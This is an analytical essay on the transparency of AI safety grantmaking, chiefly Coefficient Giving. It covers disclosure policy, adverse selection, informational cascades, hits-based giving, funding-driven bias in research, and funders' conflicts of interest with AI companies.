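Coefficient Giving described all three grants publicly in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which also names the two grantmakers who recommended Redwood's. Resolution published its own account, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, which is more informative than a database entry would be. Resolution will get a base of $108m, including a small budget for regranting, and the other $52m depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

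Delay is the most likely explanation. Coefficient says it usually publishes an entry within a few months and sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant first. It is also making grants much faster than before. In August 2026 alone it committed $352m to AI safety, more than the database showed for the first ten months of the year, even if the database figure includes its fund for catastrophic risks in general.

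Even an innocent delay misleads people who use the database. In September Coefficient said it was on track to commit over $1bn to AI safety in 2026, not counting biosecurity, whereas Manifund treats the billion as covering all catastrophic risks. Readers can't tell from the database which is right. Even the 2025 figures don't quite match. Coefficient says it committed $351m to technical safety, security and training newcomers that year, but the database shows $324m for the whole of its main AI fund. Grants may be sorted differently in the two figures, and staff are still revising old entries. The 2025 total for the general fund fell from $97m to $85m in two weeks of September.

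Coefficient deliberately leaves some grants undisclosed. It says it does this rarely, when publicity would endanger the recipient's safety or privacy or make the work much less effective. Manifund doesn't know how much money these grants involve, so an outsider can't check whether they are rare. Coefficient could publish an annual total for its undisclosed AI grants without identifying anybody.

### How Coefficient came to publish less

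Coefficient was once unusually open. Until 2016 it wrote in depth about most grants, including its hopes and reservations, as Open Philanthropy's *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* describes. It published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote about the possible drawbacks of people it had just hired, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

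In September 2016, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced a change in its approach to openness. He argued in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) that a funder can share what it learns without explaining every decision. GiveWell has to show its reasoning in full because it recommends charities to the public. Open Philanthropy was trying to give money away as well as it could, often relying on long private conversations with specialists, and he thought a broad account of its thinking would give readers nearly all the benefit of a full one. He also wanted to use the word "transparency" less because it suggested completeness.

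His most concrete argument was about time. Two blog posts on why AI risk deserved funding had taken him more than 70 hours, plus the time of many colleagues, and still only outlined the case. They drew few useful comments, and the best criticism came from specialists whom Open Philanthropy already consulted. The grantmakers had also stopped writing one document for both their colleagues and the public. Other staff now wrote the public version, which saved the grantmakers time, but that version no longer had any internal use.

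But the 70 hours went on the case for a whole cause, and a single grant needs far less. Hazell's account shows that a grantmaker already writes a recommendation for colleagues. Cutting it to a page and removing the sensitive parts might take a day. That is trivial for a $160m grant but far too long for one of BlueDot's 1,181 rapid grants, which average about $3,000. The shortage of useful comments is also unsurprising, because a reader who sees only an outline can't find the mistake in the full argument.

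Karnofsky also worried that hostile readers could anticipate the plans of a policy grant's recipient, harass the staff, or misread the grant and damage Open Philanthropy's reputation. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* later added a more serious danger, that some recipients live in countries whose governments have a history of targeting people who run charitable projects. That is a good reason to keep a grant secret indefinitely. Most political plans, by contrast, stop being sensitive after the vote, and Karnofsky intended to delay publishing such grants until he had a good way to talk about them. The risk of being misread is a much weaker reason for secrecy, because it could justify hiding any embarrassing grant.

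The table shows what Coefficient has published about a typical grant.

| Period | Usual public record |
|---|---|
| Before September 2016 | A detailed account, with hopes and reservations |
| September 2016 to mid-2025 | A short summary of the recipient's work, and a detailed account of some grants |
| Since mid-2025 | A database entry |

In 2023 Coefficient stopped naming most individuals who received grants and removed some names from old pages, but left the amounts and subject areas. When it changed its name in November 2025, it replaced the central database with a separate list for each fund and began naming the funds' donors if they agreed. Its communications director wrote that "radical transparency didn't scale well".

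The old policy includes another motive that Karnofsky's post doesn't mention. Open Philanthropy wanted to be able to write very little about a grant, for instance when the recipient was uncomfortable, without the short entry looking "extremely unusual". If a funder explains 99 grants out of 100, people will wonder about the other one, so a funder with a few delicate grants has some reason to say less about all of them.

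### Donors who want privacy

Rich donors have reason to stay anonymous because so many people ask them for money. Charities are already looking for introductions to Anthropic's employees, and an employee named on a list of donors would probably hear from many of them.

Funders may also fear legal or political attacks. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, for information, including about their funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, but the groups regarded the demands as intimidation. Such cases might well lead a donor to give anonymously, though keeping a name off a website gives little protection against a subpoena, which can reach private records. Hidden funding may even make a subpoena easier to justify, since a company has less reason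 to demand a list of donors that is already public.

Anonymity also hides possible conflicts of interest from readers. A donor might own shares in a company that the research criticises, or in that company's main competitor. Astralis partly addresses this by publishing rules that bar donations from the major AI companies and their staff, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. Readers learn something about possible conflicts without seeing donors' names, but they have to trust Astralis to apply the rules.

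### Refusals and adverse selection

Funders have better reasons to keep quiet about refusals. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch Zhang (2023) describes cases from the Long-Term Future Fund, where he helped assess applications. ("Longtermist" funders give priority to humanity's long-run future.) In one case, a respected scientist he consulted said that an applicant's supposedly new line of research was already common in that field. Other applicants had received grants before and produced nothing, or nothing very good, which Zhang thought might be the most common reason for refusal on his list. He refused a few over credible evidence of misconduct, such as plagiarism, faked data or broken contracts.

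A well-written proposal would show none of this, so a donor who read it and made no calls might fund the project. Zhang says that other funders or private donors later supported many of the projects on his list. Economists call this adverse selection, where less-informed funders end up with the applicants whom well-informed funders refuse.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a funder receives proposals for 100 projects, half of them good. After reading the proposals, it passes 40 good projects and 10 bad ones. It then calls people who have worked with the applicants. Based on their answers, it drops 8 of the bad projects and, by mistake, 2 of the good ones. It funds the remaining 38 good projects and 2 bad ones, so 95% of the projects it funds are good.

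The other 60 projects now apply to a second funder, which reads proposals the same way but doesn't know whom to call. The projects that look good to it are the ones the first funder dropped after its calls, so only 2 of the 10 projects it funds (20%) are good. If the second funder had gone first, 80% of the projects it chose by the same reading would have been good.

The second funder does much better if it is equally accurate but makes its mistakes on different projects. It then funds about 10 of the 12 good projects that the first funder missed and about 10 of the 48 remaining bad ones, so half of what it funds is good. Zhang accepts this argument for having several independent funders. He warns that grantmakers who coordinate closely may make the same errors, and that it is risky to assume every unfunded project has already failed somebody's checks.

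One of his own cases supports that warning. He was looking into minor concerns about an applicant when he learned that another grantmaker had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks. He later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true, so his caution would have deprived the field of a sound project.

Zhang says that funders often don't ask one another whom they have refused. Another manager at his fund found that some donors had backed projects because they were confident the fund would do so too, only more slowly. The fund had already rejected several of those projects. Even a funder that asks may get no answer, because some of what a grantmaker hears comes in confidence. Zhang also argues against publishing reasons for refusals, because doing so takes time, can humiliate people with little power, and might put off good applicants, and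 because one subjective judgement could start an information cascade.

These objections are strong against a public list of rejected applicants, but much weaker against answering privately when another funder asks. Funders could ask on their application forms which other funders have already said no, and whether those funders may explain why. A refusal would be only slightly informative, since some people have good reasons to distrust a former funder.

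Someone from Manifund replied to Zhang that the problem may matter less than it seems. If one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, a donor who funds them all does a net 600 units of good. On this view, the serious mistake is missing the one great project, which careful screening might cause. The commenter conceded that the answer changes if bad projects can do as much harm as good ones do good. If two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything does a net 1,000 units of harm. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to AI safety. The answer probably depends on the type of work, since a mathematician's project may fail by proving nothing, while an advocate's may turn a government against the whole subject.

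### Whether publicity distorts judgement

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a more general objection to openness in *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that openness can increase deception. People who know that the public will read what they write "may massage the truth", and employers may write references so bland that they are useless. This is a serious problem for a funder that depends on references. A former supervisor who would tell a grantmaker on the phone that an applicant never finishes anything will probably not write it in a public file.

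C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) extends the argument from honesty to skill. Experts often have reasons that they can't explain to people without their training. If they must justify themselves to the public, they can invent a reason that the public will accept or restrict themselves to choices that are easy to defend. For example, a grantmaker who has spoken to 50 founders may think, without quite being able to say why, that the 51st will cope well when her first plan fails. If he has to publish his reasons, he may fund her and write about her degree instead, or he may choose somebody with a better degree.

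Open Philanthropy used to write one document for both approval and publication, which put pressure on grantmakers to be less candid. Splitting the two let them be blunt with colleagues. After the split, communications staff drafted the public pages, grantmakers approved them, and recipients sometimes reviewed them. Such pages may be accurate, but they are a poor guide to any doubts about the grant.

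According to the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series*, Nguyen thinks that people need both trust and transparency, and that any arrangement will be a compromise because the two are in "essential tension". His argument also assumes that the experts really are experts. Outsiders can't yet tell how good AI safety grantmakers are at choosing projects, and funders withhold the records that might show it. The argument concerns reasons that are hard to put into words, so it applies less to a grant's date, amount and recipient, which are easy to state.

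Much of the audience for a funder's reasons is other grantmakers and safety researchers, who could follow an argument that would baffle the general public. Karnofsky planned to share more with people he trusted to keep it confidential. Charity evaluators have used a similar arrangement. Giving What We Can (2023), which advises donors, read Longview's private reasoning for a selection of grants before recommending the Emerging Challenges Fund. This gave donors an outside opinion while Longview kept its files private. However, public readers of the review can't check that reasoning, and the selected grants may not be typical of the rest.

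### Secrecy about people, reasons and results

Many of the best arguments for privacy protect particular people, such as a referee who gave an honest opinion, an applicant whom a funder turned down, or a recipient whose government might arrest her. These arguments don't justify withholding a funder's reasons for preferring one kind of research to another, or whether the research succeeded. Large foundations outside AI safety try to draw a similar line. The MacArthur Foundation's *Information Sharing* promises openness about grants and evaluations but reserves "zones of confidentiality" for planning and deliberation.

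Zhang's post shows that a funder can publish its reasons without naming people. Applicants can learn from it that a previous grant with no visible results will count heavily against them. But Zhang changed some details and merged some cases to protect people, so outsiders can't check whether the fund was right without the real cases, or an auditor who has seen them.

Results are easier to separate from people when the recipient is an organisation. If Resolution spends $160m and makes no progress on alignment, a report can discuss the research plan without singling out a junior employee. This is much harder with a $20,000 grant to one person, because any report of the project's failure is also about her. Coefficient's compromise since 2023 has been to publish the amount and subject area but not the name. This protects her, but it also prevents readers from connecting the grant to any paper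 she later writes, unless she discloses the funding.

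## How missing records distort what a field knows

Researchers and new donors learn what works in AI safety partly by looking at earlier grants. Funders and recipients talk more about the grants that went well than about the rest, and they rarely reveal whose opinion a decision was based on. Someone who reasons carefully from public information can therefore still be badly wrong.

### Successes without a total

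Suppose a funder can name eight grants that turned out very well. If it made 20 grants, 40% of them succeeded, but if it made 100, only 8% did. A reader who hears about the eight successes without the total can't tell what the success rate was.

This makes Coefficient's story about MATS hard to interpret. A donor who wants to repeat this success needs to know how many other small grants Coefficient made to students and untested training programmes around that time, and how those grants turned out. Berger also tells the story in the Stanford Social Innovation Review but doesn't say. lukeprog puts Coefficient's AI grants since 2015 in the hundreds, so even a dozen such successes could be a small fraction of the total.

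Over 80% of MATS alumni work in the field, but this figure also needs a comparison. The programme is so selective that the people it admits are probably already able and keen, and some would have found jobs in AI safety without it. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a good comparison group.

Even finding the MATS grant in the public record takes some guesswork. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes a $250,000 grant from December 2019, which matches Berger's account in amount, year and university. It is probably the same grant, because Open Philanthropy later gave $1.5m to the Stanford group that Berger connects with MATS and said that this followed its December 2019 support. But the 2019 page doesn't mention AI or a summer programme. Two professors who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction" planned to use the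 money for student research and a speaker series. A later Open Philanthropy entry does name MATS and lists three grants totalling $195,000.

The grant's original purpose determines which other grants MATS should be grouped with. If Coefficient meant to start a training programme for AI safety, MATS belongs with Coefficient's other attempts to do that. If it meant to teach students about catastrophes and some of them then had an excellent idea, MATS belongs with every grant for student education, and more of its success was due to luck.

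The wins that a former Coefficient grantmaker called too sensitive to describe would push the count the other way. If 100 grants produced eight public successes and seven secret ones, the real success rate would be 15%. Coefficient could publish a count like this without describing any project. The former grantmaker suggests that people considering the job ask grantmakers for more evidence directly, but for now, only people who can get a meeting with one have much chance of hearing about the secret successes.

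### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving can reasonably defend a success rate of 8%. *Hits-Based Giving* explains that Coefficient tries to maximise expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability. On this view, a $1m grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is as good as one that is certain to prevent 500. A funder that succeeds 8% of the time with bold projects may therefore do far more good than one that succeeds 40% of the time with timid ones. When Coefficient first set out the policy in 2016, as Open Philanthropy, it was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

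It may also do less good, depending on the total number of grants. The table assumes each grant costs $1m and each success does $20m worth of good.

| Grants made | Successes | Success rate | Good done per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 40% | $8.00 |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | $1.60 |
| 200 | 8 | 4% | $0.80 |

The same eight successes justify 92 failures but not 192. Nobody can put a reliable dollar value on a success in AI safety, which makes the argument for hits-based giving harder to check, but checking it still requires the full list of grants.

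Coefficient supports its policy with three cases of philanthropy: the research behind the Green Revolution in farming, the contraceptive pill and the polio vaccine. It argues that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would probably still have done a lot of good per dollar. That is true, but people remember these cases because they succeeded. A donor deciding whether to copy the approach also needs to know how many portfolios of high-risk grants contained no such success.

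When successes are rare, it is hard to tell skill from luck, even with complete records. If each grant has a 2% chance of succeeding, a funder that makes 100 grants should expect two successes. But it has a 13% chance of getting none and a 14% chance of getting four or more. Two funders could therefore make equally good choices for a decade and end up with very different results.

Forecasts offer a quicker test. Coefficient says its grant investigators forecast a grant's odds of success and track those forecasts over time. If they gave 50 grants a 70% chance of reaching some milestone, about 35 should have reached it. Coefficient could publish a comparison of forecasts and outcomes without naming anyone, which would show whether the staff know how uncertain they are. It wouldn't show whether they picked the best projects, since a grantmaker can accurately forecast the outcomes of dull projects.

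Outsiders have wanted a proper count for years. One forum post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study and offered $1,500 to whoever did it. Manifund now lists how many grants each funder made in 2025, which gives a rough total, but it warns that its numbers are often best guesses.

### One reference counted three times

Suppose a project is as likely to be good as bad, and a respected researcher recommends it. If she is three times as likely to recommend a good project as a bad one, her recommendation raises the chance that the project is good from 50% to 75%.

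Three funders call her, hear the same thing and announce their support. A fourth funder sees three endorsements and assumes that each rests on separate evidence. It triples the odds three times and gets 27 to 1, or a 96% chance that the project is good. The right answer is still 75%, so the fourth funder puts the chance of a bad project at about one in 28 when it is one in four.

The same mistake can hurt an applicant's chances. If the researcher is equally good at spotting bad projects and gives a poor reference, the chance that the project is good falls to 25%. Three refusals that all rest on her opinion, if counted as independent evidence, would make it look like 4%. A funder that likes bold projects might accept a 25% chance but would be unlikely to accept 4%.

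Funders can also mislead one another when they have no referee in common. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people who face the same decision one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. An informational cascade starts when it makes sense for someone to copy the earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence.

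In an example of their model, four funders consider a project in turn. Each makes its own check, which is right 75% of the time.

1. The first funder supports the project if its check is favourable.
2. The second supports it if its own check is favourable too. If not, the two checks cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. The third sees two approvals. The second may have been a coin toss, so it counts for less than the first, and together they give odds of 4.2 to 1, or 81%. An unfavourable check of its own would cut this to 1.4 to 1, or 58%. That is still better than even, so the third funder supports the project whatever it finds.
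4. The fourth knows this and learns nothing from the third approval. It faces the same choice as the third and also copies.

All the later funders do the same. With checks of this quality, there is a 19% chance that everybody eventually agrees on the wrong answer, and adding more funders doesn't lower it. If nine funders compared their checks and followed the majority, they would be right 95% of the time. Weak evidence doesn't delay a cascade for long, either. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that even when each person's evidence is very poor, fewer than four people on average act on their own evidence before the copying starts.

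The order in which funders decide also matters. If the best-informed funder goes first, the others have reason to follow it, and the field's apparent consensus rests on one funder's evaluation. If it goes last, the others have to evaluate the proposal themselves, and it can still overrule them. This suggests that a large, well-staffed funder such as Coefficient would add more to the field's knowledge by deciding late. That would be hard to arrange, since applicants want an answer from the largest funder first.

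Publishing reasons helps because it shares evidence that the decision alone doesn't reveal. In the example, the third funder might write that it supported the project although its technical adviser doubted the method. The fourth would then have new evidence, and similar reports from several more funders could reverse the cascade. In the 1992 model, if each check is right 75% of the time, making even one extra check public for every 1,000 decisions raises the chance of ending up with the right answer from 81% to 86%. Making ten public raises it to 98%.

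Early publicity can do harm, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that weak evidence released before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it influences the first decisions and so makes them less informative. Vague praise from a prominent funder could have this effect on a new project.

When funders give reasons, they also need to show where their evidence came from. If three funders each write "strong references" after speaking to the same referee, a fourth can still count that referee three times. If they wrote "two references, one from a former supervisor", the fourth would at least have a reason to ask whether it had called the same supervisor, and nobody would be named. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report gave written reasons for its grants, though how much each fund member wrote depended partly on how much time they had.

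Refusals are particularly easy to misread. The ACX Grants programme, which Scott Alexander runs and which covers far more than AI safety, received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), many of the other 612 had great ideas but missed out because of conflicts of interest, too little money, or too little time to evaluate them deeply enough. A funder who knew only that ACX had rejected a project would learn very little about its quality.

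Real grantmakers don't decide in a fixed order, and they disagree about what is worth funding. The first funder can also prevent a cascade by calling the others and telling them frankly what it found. These calls protect funders who know each other much more than they protect a new donor, who may see only a list of grants.

### Failures that leave no trace

A researcher who abandons a project usually has little reason to write about it. The money has run out, an account of the failure may hurt her next application, and journals prefer positive results.

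Suppose ten teams try the same approach to making AI systems safe. If the approach is promising, each team has a 50% chance of a good result. If it isn't, each has a 10% chance of getting one by luck. Two teams get good results and publish honest papers about them, and the other eight give up without telling anyone. A reader who initially gave the approach a 50% chance of being promising, and who knows only about the two papers, would raise that to 96%. A reader who knew about all ten attempts would lower it to 18%.

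An eleventh team that reads those papers may then spend a year and $150,000 learning what eight teams already know. Researchers in the field's main offices may hear about the failures over lunch, but a student in another country, who needs the information more, probably won't.

There are few well-documented cases of this in AI safety. The disappointing bets that Coefficient names in *Hits-Based Giving* are all in other fields: gene drives against malaria, which haven't yet saved lives; advocacy for pandemic preparedness, which failed to secure most of the proposed funding; and science projects that stalled. Zhang's post on refused applications mentions people whose earlier grants had produced nothing, but doesn't identify the work. Coefficient expects some of its grants to have no impact, so AI safety has presumably had more failures than the public has heard about. Nobody knows how many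 there are or how often a second team has repeated one.

The clearest case is probably the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. In 2018 it announced that it would keep the results of its new research directions private by default, partly for fear that they might help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. In December 2020 it said that progress had been slow and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the work to make it their main focus. Most organisations don't announce that they have abandoned a project, but MIRI did, so outsiders know that it gave up on something important. They still know little about what it tried or why it failed.

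Google DeepMind's interpretability team did much better in March 2025, when it reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The team had spent a long time on the method, but found that simpler ones were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and said it was making sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Other researchers could examine the tests and decide whether to keep working on the method. However, the team had secure jobs at a rich company, and a researcher living on a six-month grant takes a bigger risk by publishing such a report.

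A useful account of a failure needs to explain why the project stopped. If the idea was wrong, others should avoid it, but if the researcher got a job elsewhere, somebody else might want to continue. The account should also name the AI models used, because a method that fails on one generation of models may work on the next. Writing this down doesn't have to take long. One grant recipient published *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* along with the full text of the application, having agonised for days over how much to ask for with no other grants to go by. Medical researchers go further and register many trials before starting them, so that a missing result is at least noticeable.

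### When it is reasonable to trust what you can't check

In a 1942 essay on the norms of science, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists treat findings as common property and regard secrecy as a breach of the rules. He also described "organized scepticism", which means suspending judgement until the evidence is in and then examining it critically. The two norms depend on each other, because a sceptic can't properly assess the two good papers in the example above unless the other eight teams share what they found.

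Funders hold much of the record of what a field has tried and what happened. That record is part of the field's evidence, even though a decision to fund someone isn't a finding.

The philosopher John Hardwig explained why scientists can't be sceptical about everything. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) he discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Each had to accept work they couldn't check. If knowing something required personally checking all the evidence, none of the 99 would have known their own result. Hardwig concluded that it can be rational to believe something because another person has good reasons for it, even if you can't follow those reasons. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) he added that the reliability of such a belief depends on the expert's character. She must be honest, competent and careful, and must know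 the limits of her own knowledge.

This is a serious defence of trust networks. A grantmaker can't repeat the five years that a supervisor spent working with an applicant, and a chief executive can't repeat the grantmaker's investigation. Requiring this would stop nearly all grantmaking.

But Hardwig's physicists eventually published a measurement, and a rival team could measure the same thing and get a different answer. Grant decisions rarely face a test like that, because nobody can rerun the year with the money given to another applicant. The nearest equivalent is a project that one funder refuses and another supports. A funder could learn something about its mistakes by following all of its refused applicants for a few years and counting how many did well elsewhere. It would still learn nothing about the projects that were abandoned for lack of money.

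Relying on a grantmaker is reasonable for people who have evidence of her honesty and skill and would probably find out if she were often wrong. Her colleagues are in that position because they have argued with her about proposals and seen what became of her earlier grants. Outsiders are not, and assurances from insiders don't help much, since outsiders then have to trust the insiders too. Those assurances may also not be independent, because several insiders may have formed their opinion of her from the same two successful grants.

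To share the insiders' trust, an outsider needs evidence about how reliable the decisions are in general, such as scored forecasts and results for every grant, including the bad ones. She doesn't need to be able to repeat every decision. Where the details must stay private, an independent reviewer could read a random sample of the files. The sample has to be random so that the funder can't choose its best work, but it needn't be large. If one file in ten contained a serious problem, a random sample of 30 would have only about a 4% chance of including none of the problem files.

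That reader would have to be free to report a serious problem and know the field well enough to recognise one. In AI safety, many of the people who know enough depend on the same few funders for their income.

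## Financial dependence, conflicts of interest and criticism

A researcher who depends on one funder may be tempted to tell it what it wants to hear, and most conflict-of-interest rules are meant to address that temptation. But a funder can also change what a field believes without tempting anyone, by paying for more work from researchers who already agree with it.

### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this effect industrial selection and illustrates it with a medical disaster. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so in the late 1970s drugs that suppressed them seemed likely to save lives. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might endanger some patients. His group tested them by counting deaths, which took years. Morganroth and Winkle, who were more enthusiastic, counted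 irregular heartbeats instead, which took days or weeks.

Drug companies funded the enthusiasts, including Morganroth, who published prolifically and chaired an industry conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Counting heartbeats gradually became the standard method, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed at least tens of thousands of people.

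Morganroth had used much the same methods before the companies funded him, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. To show that the field could have gone wrong without corruption, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 incorruptible researchers comparing a drug with no treatment. The success rate is 45% with the drug and 50% without it.

1. Each researcher has her own way of measuring success. One may record a 49% success rate for the drug and another 42%.
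2. In each round, she runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option she believes is better. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of colleagues she is in touch with.
3. There is a 2% chance each round that a researcher leaves. The newcomer who replaces her copies somebody's method, and is more likely to copy a productive researcher than an unproductive one.
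4. A company funds everyone whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. The money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round and changes nothing else.

Although everyone reports honest results and ignores the company's wishes, the company's money makes the group less likely to settle on the right answer, and more money makes this worse.

The third step helps explain why. If 4 of the 20 researchers use a method that makes the drug look better than it is, and each researcher runs 75 trials, a newcomer has a 20% chance of learning that method. If the company then pays each of the four for another 100 trials, the chance rises to 37%. It reaches 61% once eight researchers use the method.

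An independent funder can add to the bias that company funding creates. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that supports any researcher who runs more than 75 trials a round. A researcher who can run only 60 on her own doesn't qualify, but she does if the company funds another 20, so the agency ends up supporting her method too. The agency improved the group's accuracy only when it ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

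The simulated company knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out. A real funder would have to guess from earlier papers, and would sometimes fund researchers who didn't suit its purposes.

### Where philanthropy differs

Philanthropists could influence which approaches to AI safety gain ground. Researchers disagree about methods, and a few funders choose which ones to support. The researchers they fund then publish more, train more newcomers and write more references. A second funder that rewards this record is partly rewarding the first funder's choice. Public money may not be fully independent either, since Open Philanthropy supplied $5m of the National Science Foundation's $20m programme on AI safety in 2023 and 2024.

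The comparison with drug company funding is weakest on the funder's motives. A drug company profits if doctors believe its drug works, whether or not it does, but a philanthropist trying to prevent an AI disaster gains nothing from a method that fails. If she tends to prefer methods that work, her choice of whom to fund helps the field by giving more resources to the people with the best methods. But a bad method spreads just as fast when its backer sincerely believes in it.

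Medicine is also better at catching such mistakes. Researchers found that the heart drugs failed when they counted deaths, but nobody can run an equivalent trial on methods for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet. Drug regulators also restrict which methods count as proof. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that this leaves companies with less variation in methods to exploit. These restrictions didn't save the heart patients, even though regulators oversaw the process throughout, but AI safety research has no such rules.

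There is little direct evidence that grants steer AI safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis posted on LessWrong, found a mismatch between funding and research attention. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, received about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1m in grants would predict. If grants decided what people study, it should have received much less.

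The $1m figure can't be a full count of interpretability funding, because Open Philanthropy alone gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6m for interpretability in November 2023. AI companies also employ many interpretability researchers, whose salaries aren't listed as grants. The subject's popularity may therefore reflect the companies' money. In governance, funding came ahead of publications, as one would expect if money shapes research.

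### The First Monday study

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., *First Monday*, 2024) examines how the field maintains itself. Ahmed and colleagues treat people drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analyse four of its activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

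Ahmed and colleagues argue that the AI safety community's recruitment and research reinforce each other. In their opening illustration, a student joins a reading group, picks up the community's ideas from its forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Philanthropists pay for much of this. Ahmed and colleagues single out the FTX Future Fund, whose grants in 2022 expanded the community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI.

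The study is a useful description of how someone can enter the field, learn its methods and find work without meeting many people who reject its assumptions. It is much weaker evidence about the influence of money, because it doesn't compare what people believed or studied with and without grants. It also deliberately leaves out neighbouring groups, such as the "AI ethics" researchers who concentrate on present-day harms, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than they are. The study notes that the community remained strong after the Future Fund collapsed, though other donors were still funding it.

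Detailed replies to the study are hard to find. When somebody posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one reader complained that neither stated the main point. Ahmed has since sharpened her criticism. In the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she describes a community sustained by an urgency that it keeps reproducing, and attributes much of this to American hostility to China. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on the study in a longer history of the idea that machines might escape human control.

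Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a milder version of the complaint. By building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of these is job security, since a tenured professor who annoys a funder loses a grant but keeps her salary, while an independent researcher may lose both.

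### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI's nonprofit $30m over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant page disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

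Few funders have published anything as awkward about themselves as Open Philanthropy's disclosure of Karnofsky's friendships with OpenAI researchers. Readers could see that the grant decision wasn't made at arm's length and could discount Open Philanthropy's praise of OpenAI. But they couldn't tell whether Open Philanthropy would have made the same grant to strangers. Karnofsky's friendships may have biased him, but they also gave him unusually good information about the researchers' competence and seriousness. In Li's study of medical grants, close ties had both effects. To separate them here, readers would have needed a second assessment by somebody without the ties.

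The disclosure, written in 2017, also went out of date. Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018. In 2021 she and her brother founded Anthropic with several colleagues, and Karnofsky, by then her husband, left OpenAI's board. He joined Anthropic in 2025. Anyone judging Open Philanthropy's later decisions about either company needed to know all this.

Disclosing who shared a house could not show whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was a good idea. Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money itself. Two years later OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and it went on to lead the race to build more powerful systems. People still disagree about whether Karnofsky's board seat made the company more careful or the grant mostly gave it credibility.

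### Funders' shares in AI companies

According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Moskovitz, Tuna and their foundation own no part of OpenAI. But Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic's $124m funding round in 2021, which Jaan Tallinn led. Other investors included Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which Manifund lists as a former name of Macroscopic.

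Four of Manifund's thirteen funders have links to early investors in a single AI company. Those four gave $484m in 2025, or 85% of the total. The investments don't prove a conflict today, because some of the investors may have sold their shares. Tuna also says that at the time of the investments, it wasn't obvious that AI companies would make money. But when several funders support the same research, their financial interests may not be independent.

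Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said they wanted to put any large profit back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes India put the stake at about $500m that November, and Anthropic's value has multiplied since. The couple can no longer profit personally from the shares, but their philanthropy will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well. In principle, a grantmaker who funds a campaign for strict rules on Anthropic could reduce her own future budget.

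Coefficient Giving adopted a stronger safeguard in October 2026. It plans to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies as well as make grants, because some of the most important safety work happens there. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that Coefficient will normally donate any equity it receives to the foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will then have a financial interest in the companies, and Coefficient hopes this will keep its AI policy work "credibly independent". Manifund reports that Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way by the end of 2027.

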